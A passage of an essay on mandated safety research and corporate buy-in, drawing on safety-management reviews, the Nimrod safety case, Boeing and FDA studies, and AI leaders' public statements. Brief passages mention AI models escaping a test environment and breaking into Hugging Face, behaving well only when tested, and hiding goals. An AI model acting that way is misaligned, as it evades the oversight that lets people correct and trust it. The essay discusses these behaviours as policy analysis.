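Most later research measures commitment by surveying staff rather than inferring it from how a company responds to a rule. A typical questionnaire lists statements, such as that managers act quickly on reported hazards or would rather miss a deadline than take a risk, and employees mark how far they agree. Researchers average the answers into a score for management commitment, often as one part of a wider measure called safety climate, the staff's shared impression of how much safety matters at work. They then test whether companies or people with higher scores have fewer accidents.

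Asking employees about management's commitment to safety is sensible, since they see what managers do when safety costs money. But the method has several faults that tend to make commitment look more important than it is.

The most common fault in these surveys is that the same people rate both management commitment and safety. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, covers 37 studies, 18 of which used only self-reports of safety. An employee who likes her employer may rate both her managers and her own safe behaviour highly, while a disgruntled colleague rates both low. The two ratings will then correlate even if management commitment has no effect on safety. Researchers call this common-source bias, or common method variance.

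A small calculation shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that true commitment and true safety, as employees see them, are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Suppose also that each employee's general mood about the company has a variance of 0.5 and shifts both answers by the same amount. The two answers then share a variance of 0.5, and each has a total variance of 1.5, so their correlation is

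0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33

The survey would show a moderate correlation where none exists. Asking half of the staff about their managers and the other half about safety would remove the effect of individual moods, but not the effect of a mood the whole workplace shares, for example after redundancies. Accident records help more, although they depend on how willing people are to report accidents.

Researchers can interpret a high number of reports in opposite ways. Marcus treats many reported events as a sign of poor safety. In an Australian airline study by Edkins, staff at a site with a new safety programme filed 48 hazard reports, while staff at a comparison site filed nine, and Edkins took this as a success. Both interpretations are reasonable in context, because the airline programme was meant to encourage reporting. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005) describe the airline study in *The Effectiveness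 of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* and add that the two sites may not have been comparable to begin with.

Reverse causation, in which the safety record shapes what staff think of their managers, is harder to avoid. Researchers who ask staff about commitment today and compare the answers with last year's accidents can't tell whether commitment prevented accidents or the accident record influenced the answers. Measuring commitment first and counting accidents afterwards is better, but earlier accidents may already have influenced the answers. Thomas complains that many researchers nonetheless write as if commitment had caused the fall in accidents.

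Some measures of commitment depend less on opinion. Robson and colleagues describe a project by Pearse in which small metalworking companies in Sydney received guidelines for managing safety and were audited twice, several months apart. The 16 companies that stayed in the project improved by an average of nine points out of 100. Change was most consistently associated with a company having drawn up a plan and put resources into managing safety, which could be as simple as making an existing employee responsible. This comes close to measuring buy-in. But the companies were volunteers, and two thirds of the companies Pearse approached had refused, so the most sceptical managers were probably missing.

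### What the reviews found

A safety management system is a company's formal arrangements for finding, assessing and controlling hazards. Regulators began to favour these systems in the 1970s, as they moved away from detailed rules and made companies responsible for managing their own risks. Requiring such a system is similar to requiring safety research, since both oblige a company to look for dangers that the regulator has not listed. According to Thomas, the usual components came less from evidence than from a collection of sensible practices that regulators assembled when companies asked how to comply.

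He searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles. Only 37 tested whether these systems or their components worked, and just 14 of those dealt with rare catastrophes. The other 23 dealt with ordinary injuries at work. In two studies, companies with certified systems had significantly lower accident rates. Researchers disagreed about which components mattered. Management commitment and good communication came up most often in the self-report studies, where common-source bias is worst.

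The studies with objective records are less consistent. Mearns and colleagues found that British offshore oil and gas installations with more management commitment had fewer accidents. Glendon and Litherland found no relation between how Australian road workers perceived safety management and how safely they behaved under observation. Hale and colleagues (2010) compared attempts by Dutch companies to improve safety. According to Thomas's summary, the more successful companies got shop-floor workers and line managers talking constructively, motivated the line managers, and learned more from monitoring. If motivating line managers caused the improvement, a company can create some buy-in among people who lacked it. But companies that motivate their line managers may simply be better run.

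The most important results for catastrophic risk are negative. Hurst and colleagues found that scores on a standard safety management audit did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances at hazardous European sites. Elliott and colleagues found only weak evidence that American companies with fewer everyday injuries also had fewer major process accidents. A company that is good at preventing falls can still be bad at preventing explosions. Similarly, an AI developer that is careful about offensive answers or privacy may be careless about loss of control, so a general reputation for safety is weak evidence of the quality of its research on catastrophic risk.

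Rare disasters are also very hard to study statistically. Suppose that 100 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. The expected number of disasters over ten years is one. If committed managers halved the risk at 50 of the plants, the expected number would fall to 0.75. No comparison of accident records could detect that difference, although halving the risk would be well worth the effort. A lack of evidence that commitment prevents catastrophes is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't.

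Thomas acknowledges in his discussion that even the most recent research cannot adequately answer whether safety management systems work. In his summary he is more confident and promises transport companies a positive return on their commitment. Later writers have repeated the more confident claim. De Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, cite a 2012 review, evidently his, as concluding that such systems improved safety in aviation, shipping and rail, but Thomas found three studies in aviation, two in shipping and none in rail.

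### Compulsory and voluntary systems

If belief is essential, safety systems that companies adopt voluntarily should do much better than those required by law. Robson and colleagues set out to compare the two. Among more than 4,800 search results, they found four studies of voluntary systems and five of compulsory ones that were of acceptable quality, and all nine reported improvements.

The compulsory systems came from Norway, which required companies to run internal safety controls, and from two Canadian provinces that passed safety laws in the 1970s. Various studies found that companies implemented more of the system over time, that workers took a larger part in safety, and that injuries causing lost working time became less frequent. Results for voluntary systems included drops of 23 and 52 percent in two employers' injury insurance rates.

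This counts against the strong claim that safety work without buy-in is worthless, since some of the companies that were compelled must have been reluctant. It does not test the weak claim, because no study compared compulsory and voluntary systems directly, and the two sets of studies measured different things in different countries. Three of the four studies of voluntary systems covered a single workplace or organisation, and Robson and colleagues suspected that journals had been more willing to publish successes. They judged the evidence too thin to recommend for or against such systems.

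They also describe research by Gallagher on 20 Australian companies that had adopted safety systems. In three of them, senior managers drove the system and involved their staff, and the focus was on removing hazards rather than correcting workers' behaviour. These three had above-average results and falling injuries. Companies where safety was marginal to the business and the focus was on workers' behaviour did less well. We would expect this pattern if commitment matters, but the successful companies differed from the others in several ways at once, and there were only three of them. Gallagher's experts also worried that good audit results could give a false sense of security.

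### The Dutch hospital programme

The Netherlands later required every public hospital to adopt a certified safety management system, under a national programme that ran from 2008 to 2012. Hospitals also had to follow guidelines on ten priorities, such as not mixing up patients. The programme aimed to halve adverse events and potentially preventable deaths within five years. De Bell and colleagues reviewed it alongside patient safety policy in Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand, and found that only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted such a system.

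Some aspects of safety in Dutch hospitals improved, but even with certification, hospitals varied considerably in how they carried out the programme and in the results they attributed to it. De Bell and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the programme's effect, because most of the documents they reviewed were policies and descriptions rather than evaluations. Differences in buy-in could explain the variation between hospitals, but so could differences in money, staffing or skill.

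An earlier report on the same review, *The implementation of Safety Management Systems in healthcare* (Zhelev, de Bell and colleagues, 2025), adds that improvement also varied within hospitals. Departments of one hospital share a board and a certificate, so the board's commitment alone can't explain why some parts improved and others did not. Some of the variation may arise because certain errors are easier to prevent. But department heads and staff also decide how seriously to take a new procedure. A survey of commitment at an AI developer would therefore need to cover the managers who assign people to safety projects as well as the chief executive.

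## Case records from aviation and medicine

Accident inquiries and enforcement files are better than surveys of management commitment for learning how safety work goes wrong inside a company. Investigators read the internal documents, question the staff and compare the paperwork with the machine, whereas surveys can rank companies but rarely show how the work failed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a bay in the lower fuselage, where a hot air duct ignited it.

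The Ministry of Defence (MOD) already had an analysis that should have found this danger. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft is safe for a given use in given conditions. The safety case was meant to identify and deal with hazards before they caused a catastrophe.

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the safety case. An MOD project team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The safety case therefore had a defined question, a budget and an outside reviewer, which is more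 than most AI rules now require.

The result was badly wrong about the part of the aircraft where the fire started. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the accident, goes through the errors in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which it uses to teach others how to avoid such failures.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
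| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were leaking about 30 times a year in 1988 |

Avoiding these errors did not require difficult research. Aircrew knew when the duct was in use, and a maintenance engineer could have looked for the fire extinguisher. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took part in writing the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

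BAE listed the fire hazard but never properly assessed it or many others, according to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The company left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

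The MOD team then had to deal with the open hazards itself, and it classified the fire risk as tolerable. According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

The safety case passed only one of the four tests of research quality, the test of its question, and that was because regulations had set the question. Its methods were unlikely to reveal bad news because nobody compared the documents with the aircraft. BAE concealed the gaps in its results, and the MOD did nothing about the hazard that mattered. The safety case may also have done harm, because anyone worried about a fire in that bay would have read that an extinguisher protected it.

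### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People at all three organisations thought they already knew the aircraft was safe and only had to document it. They came to treat the job as filling in forms, and saw a hazard without an assessment as unfinished paperwork rather than a possible fire.

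Thirty years of flying without a particular kind of fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for those 30 years. By a standard statistical rule, we can then be 95 percent confident only that the fire happens less than once in about 100,000 hours, which for this fleet is once every ten years. The Nimrod had also changed between entering service in 1969 and the 2006 accident. British Aerospace had added the extra air conditioning in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and the whole fleet had aged. According to the Military Aviation Authority, another Nimrod had already ditched in the sea after electrical and mechanical failures led to a fire that the crew could not put out.

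An AI developer that has released many models without a catastrophe could make the same mistake. Its record comes mostly from weaker models with less access to the world, so it is limited evidence about the next model.

People continued to believe the aircraft was safe even after a clear warning. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The review calls this a missed "wake up call". If people had only lacked information, the rupture should have made them look again at the ducts. Their belief therefore seems to have affected how they interpreted new evidence as well as how hard they searched for it.

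But other causes could explain much of the failure. The MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years while it reorganised. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. That conflict became markedly worse in the following years, according to a chapter of the review on the website of the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA. The MOD team put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case, and BAE rushed its part. An overworked team might have missed some of the same hazards even if it had believed in the risk.

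When a coroner accused the MOD of a "cavalier approach to safety", Haddon-Cave replied in his review that the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure, not indifference. But engineers who did not want anyone to die could still lack buy-in if they thought the aircraft was already safe.

Some witnesses thought senior officers' priorities had changed. A former senior officer told the inquiry that people once had to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budget. Haddon-Cave (2013) quotes him in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, along with a junior officer who said that when a very senior officer takes an interest in safety, everyone does. Both spoke after the accident, when blaming the leadership was easy. Still, their account helps explain why a shortage of money is hard to separate from a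 lack of belief in the risk, because leaders who considered the Nimrod safe had less reason to protect the budget for checking it.

### Who should do the analysis

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the MOD keep them, write them itself and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major part in the work.

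Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence at an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a railway inspector told him that safety cases by outside consultants were completely ineffective. A report that Cullen commissioned suggested that employees who help write a safety case feel that it belongs to them and become more committed to its arguments. This evidence is professional opinion, though, and nobody had measured the effect.

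The advice to bring the work in-house conflicts with the proposal to let AI developers meet a safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Nonprofit researchers who believe in the risk would have a motive that BAE and QinetiQ lacked. But they could still repeat the Nimrod errors if they had to rely on a developer's description of how it trains and runs its models. In-house work also has an advantage in aviation that it lacks in AI. Aircrew die if the safety case is wrong, whereas employees of an AI company face no more danger from a catastrophe than anyone else.

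### Boeing's safety management system

Boeing doubted the value of a formal safety system before it agreed to introduce one. In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked manufacturers for their views on a rule requiring safety management systems. Boeing replied that it supported the principles but already had mature processes and expected little actual benefit to its safety and compliance. It wanted adoption to be voluntary. The reply appears in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which an independent panel wrote in 2024.

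Six years later, Boeing made a binding commitment to use a safety management system across design, production and maintenance. The commitment was part of the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), which resolved 13 enforcement cases against the company, most of which involved apparent failures to correct problems. The agreement also gave Boeing ten business days to send the FAA a risk assessment whenever the FAA or Boeing's own safety boards identified a safety issue.

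The agreement went further than most rules in trying to secure managers' commitment. Boeing had to name the executives responsible for compliance, include compliance in managers' evaluations, and consider the FAA's opinion of those managers. The chief executive had to write to all employees at least once a year about what the company expected of them. These requirements cover many of the outward signs of buy-in, and a regulator can check each one.

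In February 2021 the FAA imposed $5.4 million in deferred penalties under its 2015 agreement with Boeing because the company had missed some of its targets and some managers had not given compliance sufficient priority, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $6.61 million in FAA Penalties* (2021). Boeing had paid $12 million when it signed the agreement. A separate settlement over unsuitable parts on its 737 aircraft required Boeing to carry out more risk analyses, according to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases*. Boeing had already promised this kind of work under the 2015 agreement.

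Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The Justice Department concluded that two Boeing employees had defrauded the government by withholding details of a software system involved in the crashes. The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million for not fulfilling terms of long-running safety agreement* (2021) reports that this case ended in a $2.5 billion settlement, including a fine of $244 million. That fine was about 45 times the penalty for neglecting the 2015 agreement. A company comparing the two fines would have had much more reason to fear the consequences of an accident than those of poor preventive work.

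The crashes do not show that the safety management system failed because people didn't believe in the risk. Boeing began developing the MAX before it signed the agreement, and although withholding information from a regulator is dishonest, an engineer who believed in the risk might also do it under pressure. The Day also reports that investigators found the FAA's oversight fragmented, which left risks unexamined.

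### What the expert panel found in 2024

Congress ordered an independent review after the crashes. The FAA panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with employees of Boeing and the FAA.

By then Boeing had made changes that look like commitment to safety from its leaders. Its board had set up a permanent safety committee and given itself the power to reclaim executives' bonuses over safety violations. The company had also opened a confidential internal reporting channel and appointed a chief safety officer. In 2020 the FAA had accepted the safety management system in Boeing's airliner business as meeting international standards.

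The panel agreed that the written procedures followed those standards, but it found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which confused employees, and staff at all levels knew little about the company's safety measurements. Interviewees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Isidore and Wallace (2024) reported in *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* that the panel found no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's own descriptions.

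These findings allow two interpretations. Boeing's leaders may have become sincere about safety after 2019 but failed to persuade the rest of a very large company. Or they may have been more interested in appearing committed, and staff may have noticed. The panel's contacts with the company slightly favour the second interpretation. Boeing was then promoting a slogan that urged employees to seek, speak and listen, but the panel observed plenty of speaking and little seeking or listening. Boeing asked the panel members very few questions, although they had long experience of safety systems elsewhere.

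Several interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and employees seemed to regard the review as an audit, so their answers may have been guarded. If so, they probably hid problems rather than exaggerated them. The panel did not investigate particular accidents, so it could not tell how much the confusion affected the aircraft. Serious quality problems became public during the panel's work. Fox Business' *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds* refers to reports that an Alaska Airlines plane had left the factory without some of its bolts.

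The Senate Commerce Committee responded by calling for a "real" safety management system "with teeth". Congress had told the FAA in 2020 to require manufacturers to have such systems, and the FAA was still completing the rule when the panel reported. A legal duty would give the regulator more power over a company that neglected its system. It would do less to reduce the confusion, since Boeing's procedures already met the relevant standards on paper.

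The Boeing case suggests that even when an AI developer's chief executive believes in the risk, researchers still need to see the company reward people who report bad news.

### Good work under unwilling managers

Boeing also provides an example of employees doing required safety work properly against their managers' wishes. The FAA lets some Boeing employees inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf. In that role, they are legally representatives of the FAA and must act independently of Boeing.

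The FAA found that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who inspect its aircraft and issue their certificates, or had interfered with their inspection of a 787-9. It also found that some of them reported to managers who did not hold approved posts. The employees still fulfilled their duties and made sure that aircraft were in a safe condition before issuing certificates, according to the FAA's statement in Aviation Week's *FAA Blasts Boeing's Commercial Operation For Ongoing Noncompliance*.

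This is good evidence against the strong claim that safety work is worthless at an unwilling company. The inspectors had their own legal role and a standard to apply, so their managers' attitude did not determine the result. The arrangement was still fragile. Boeing later moved these employees further away from the business units, but the 2024 panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

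A law could give some safety researchers at AI companies a similar position. They would work inside the company, using its models and computing power, but would owe certain duties to the regulator. This would probably protect standard tests better than open-ended research. An inspector who refuses to approve an aircraft can cite the rule it doesn't meet, but a researcher who wants another three months to look for hidden goals in a model has no such rule to cite, and her manager can easily reassign her.

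### Why inquiries cannot give a rate

Inquiries usually follow failures, so they can't establish how often grudging safety work leads to disaster. Suppose that companies write 1,000 safety cases, half of them careful and half perfunctory, and that each system has a 1 percent chance of an accident regardless of its safety case. We would expect ten accidents, five of them in systems with perfunctory safety cases. The reports on those five would be damning, even though the quality of the safety case had no effect on the chance of an accident.

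If perfunctory work instead doubled the risk to 2 percent, ten of the 15 expected accidents would follow perfunctory work, but the reports would read much the same. The other 490 of the 500 perfunctory safety cases would pass without an accident, and nobody would investigate them.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because once investigators know that a duct started a fire, the unassessed hazard stands out from the rest of the list more than it did in 2004. Haddon-Cave also found 12 parallels between the organisational causes of the Nimrod accident and those of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, including budget cuts, outsourcing and optimism after past success. He considered the resemblance uncanny. The same causes may recur, but many organisations that never have a disaster also cut budgets and outsource work.

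These records can show that a particular chain of events is possible and how each step led to the next. The Nimrod review shows that an organisation can pay for a required analysis, have an outsider approve it and still end up with false statements about its most dangerous hazard. People who design research requirements therefore can't assume that funding and outside approval are enough. To learn how common such failures are, we need records that also cover successes.

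### Studies that drug companies owe the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of studies that companies must carry out after it approves their drugs. These studies are the closest match to required AI safety research, because the regulator identifies a question that nobody can yet answer, and the company must pay for and run the study knowing that the result could damage its own product.

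The FDA traditionally expected two good trials before it approved a drug. It now often approves promising drugs on fewer and shorter trials and leaves some questions until after approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that researchers have linked faster approvals to more safety problems once a drug is on the market. Some trials measure only a surrogate, such as whether a tumour shrinks, and a later study has to check whether patients live longer or feel better.

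*Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that about 90 percent of postmarketing studies between 1990 and 2004 were commitments that companies had agreed to. A law that took effect in March 2008 gave the FDA more power to demand studies, and the agency began to distinguish legal requirements from voluntary commitments.

Companies are under pressure to agree even to the "voluntary" studies, because they make these commitments to the FDA while it is deciding whether they may sell the drug. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of compulsion. The groups also address different questions, since the FDA can require some studies but has to negotiate over others, such as those on how well a drug works over many years. A difference in completion between the groups could therefore reflect how hard the studies were.

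A legal requirement does not guarantee that study results arrive on time. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* reports that it is unclear how far the FDA can ensure that companies finish either kind of study by the deadline. The results were supposed to inform doctors quickly but have not consistently done so, and patients meanwhile take the drug without that evidence.

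The way the FDA closes postmarketing requirements may give companies a reason to delay the required studies. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* reports that the agency marks a requirement as fulfilled after reviewing the final report, but can also release the company if the study is no longer feasible or would no longer provide useful data. Delay can make a study infeasible because once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else. An AI developer could benefit in the same way by postponing research on a model until a newer one had replaced it, so a research requirement should have deadlines before release or soon after it.

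A company can also complete a required study without answering the regulator's question. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares decisions in Europe and the United States and checks whether companies carried out their required studies in patients like those for whom the regulator had approved the drug. A study counts as dissimilar if, for example, the regulator approved the drug for patients whose earlier treatment had failed, but the company tested it in people who had not yet had any treatment. Even if such a trial were well designed and honestly reported, it could leave doctors uncertain about the drug's effect on the patients they are treating, and a regulator that only counted completed studies would not notice the problem.

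### Disbelief or commercial interest

Financial incentives seem a more natural explanation than disbelief for problems with drug studies. Pharmaceutical companies know that drugs can have serious side effects, and they employ many people to look for them. But once a drug is on sale, another safety study costs money and can reduce revenue, while a trial in a new group of patients may open a larger market. A company could delay the safety study and hurry the trial without doubting that both were important.

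If disbelief were the main problem, companies would neglect studies of dangers they considered unlikely, whatever the results might do to sales. They would instead work quickly on studies that could increase sales, and slowly on the rest, if commercial interest were the main problem. Companies and other researchers also run trials on drugs for which the FDA has asked for no clinical study, so they clearly don't need to be compelled when they have their own reasons to want an answer.

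Drug studies in children allow a sharper comparison, because American law requires some and rewards others. The FDA can require a company to test a new drug in children. Under a separate programme, a company that completes studies the FDA has requested receives six extra months of protection from generic competitors. The same company may have one drug under each rule. If it finished the rewarded study promptly and the required one late, a general lack of concern for children could not explain the difference, though the required study might have been harder to carry out.

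Commercial interest also explains Boeing's conduct fairly well, since missed deliveries cost the company money at once and an accident was only possible. It explains the Nimrod case less well, because the MOD sold nothing and lost an aircraft and its crew, so it had good reason to want an accurate safety case. BAE and QinetiQ could save effort by doing poor work on the safety case, but the ministry's failure to check that work is easier to explain if its staff thought there was nothing to find.

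If an AI company neglects safety research because it costs too much, a regulator may be able to fix the problem with larger penalties or a reward for good results, without changing anyone's mind. If the company's leaders sincerely think there is nothing to find, a reward will bring in more reports, but the regulator will have to check for itself whether anyone looked. A reward also has to be valuable enough to motivate the research. Six months of extra protection is worth most on a best-selling drug, so it attracts research to drugs with large sales, whether or not those are the drugs doctors most need to understand in children.

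## What leaders and researchers at AI developers believe

Nobody can directly observe whether the leaders of an AI company believe in the risk. Their public statements may not reflect their beliefs, since they make them with investors, customers, courts and governments listening. The statements are better evidence of which doubts a leader will defend in public, which matters because different doubts would undermine different parts of a research programme.

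### Four kinds of scepticism

People who reject calls for more safety work can mean at least four things:

- Catastrophe is impossible, or too unlikely to matter. Leaders who think so have no reason to search hard, and would probably accept a clean test result as readily as the Nimrod teams accepted their aircraft's flying record.
- Catastrophe is possible but too distant to study now. Leaders with this view would put the work off until models are more capable, though evidence of rapid progress could change their minds.
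- Misuse is dangerous but misalignment is not. A developer could then do excellent research on keeping criminals and terrorists from using its models, and none on whether a model has unintended aims.
- The danger is real, but competition and liability already give companies enough reason to deal with it. Research would go wherever customers or courts would punish a failure.

Someone who trusts competition and liability may worry about AI as much as anyone and object only to making safety research mandatory. Several leaders now take this position, which is the easiest to defend in public.

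### What the sceptics have said

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has come closest to calling catastrophe impossible. In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, though that claim covers only that date. In the same interview he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to assign engineers to safety and verification, as Hong reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026). A few weeks earlier he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the industry, so a slowdown would presumably reduce its sales.

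A company's signature on a safety commitment is a poor guide to what its leader thinks. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told the New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. If he is right, many of the scenarios in which people lose control of AI can't happen. Mistral still signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that year, promising not to deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below a threshold.

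The best-known claim that catastrophe is too distant to worry about came from Andrew Ng in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison is harder to defend when developers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, soon. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years.

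The same essay comes closest to the view that misuse matters and misalignment does not. To guard against cyberattacks, Zuckerberg wants developers to lend engineers to help the government protect critical infrastructure, and to share unfinished versions of new models so that officials can find weaknesses early. He is less worried about biological and chemical weapons, because people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage with them.

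His view on misalignment is less clear. He wants humanity to keep control over superintelligence, but he calls the usual view of alignment "fundamentally flawed". He argues that people's values conflict, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone. He would give everybody a superintelligence and let people keep each other in check, as institutions do in a democracy.

Distributing personal agents widely addresses whose aims an AI should serve, but not whether the AI will pursue the aims its user gave it. If a training error left a billion of these agents with the same unintended aim, wide distribution would not make them check each other. Zuckerberg does suggest monitoring in case AI systems begin to build better successors (recursive self-improvement) and the risk of losing control grows, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. The column is critical, and its writer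 discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg also said that centralised power worried him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss. Leaders can accept that a risk exists but still rank it low, and the ranking probably affects a research budget more than whether they accept the risk.

### Competition and liability

Zuckerberg made the case for ordinary incentives most fully on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down. Zuckerberg replied on X that every developer already has reason to train its models safely, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask and a company whose model causes harm faces significant liability. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg cited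 Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example and said that most of Meta's compute would go to serving users.

Huang expressed a similar view on the same day. He said companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). He also said market forces were already in place and no new laws were necessary, according to Business Today's *'If you're not confident... don't release it'*.

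Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made four points in support of Zuckerberg, on alignment, governance, liability and self-improvement. He also expected customers to move to better-aligned models, Business Today reports. But he already treated loss of control as a real danger in September, when he called a race towards recursive self-improvement "one of the riskiest pathways for potential loss of control", according to Asianet Newsable, and wanted independent oversight of the safety criteria for releasing models.

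He later went further in a post on 22 November, writing that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over AI systems that improve themselves without restriction, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans. Sfrijan reports in *Șeful AI de la Meta, despre viitorul omenirii* (2026) that he wanted the industry to change direction. On this point he now sounds closer to Amodei than to Huang.

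Zuckerberg's views have changed less. After the White House accord, he told the Financial Times that he was much closer to seeing AI as a technology that engineers can make safe with ordinary safeguards, according to Khaberni's *زوكربيرغ لا يخشى خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة*. Portfolio's *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026) reports that in his October interviews he also argued that developers should treat alignment as part of daily work rather than a separate project.

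That last argument would make it even harder to decide what counts towards a minimum share for safety, because a company could report much of its ordinary engineering as safety research without lying.

None of these statements establishes what Zuckerberg privately thinks. Constantin points out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (2026) that plaintiffs suing four of Meta's rivals now use the same argument against coordination as Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg therefore has a legal reason to make this argument whether or not he believes it. Yank-Jacobs, who criticises him sharply in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (2026), leaves open whether the August essay is a cover for Meta's business interests or a sincere mistake.

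### What the market would pay for

Zuckerberg is right that some alignment work has commercial value. A company will lose customers to competitors if its agent deletes the wrong files, leaks private messages or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Even a company unconcerned about catastrophe would therefore put good people on these problems and judge their work by whether it fixed them. This avoids much of the difficulty with unmeasured effort, because the company wants the result and not just the report. Some of the methods, such as monitoring an agent's actions, should also help against more serious misalignment.

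The argument is much weaker where customers don't notice the fault, or notice it too late to buy from someone else.

| Problem | Who would notice | Work that competition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads or ignores instructions | The customer, almost at once | Serious |
| An outsider hijacks an agent | The customer, after an attack | Serious, perhaps only after a scandal |
| A user gets help with a crime | The victims | Some, depending on the courts and the press |
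| A model attacks outsiders during internal tests | The outsiders | Little beyond avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity |
| A model behaves well only when it detects a test | Possibly nobody, until it does harm | Little |
| A future model escapes human control | Everyone, too late to change supplier | Little |

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Customers could not have prevented this by choosing another product, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally.

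Liability might fill part of the gap. Meta had just agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle American states' claims that it designed its social networks to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. But the money comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion runs a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can expect to lose at most $20 billion. Liability would then give it a tenth of the incentive it should have. It would give the company no incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

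Competition and liability should therefore lead companies to do good work on the reliability of today's agents, but much less on hidden aims or control of future systems. A legal minimum would add the most if it covered the problems at the bottom of the table. If it covered alignment in general, a company that shared Zuckerberg's view could meet it with work it would have done anyway.

### Leaders who call for a slowdown

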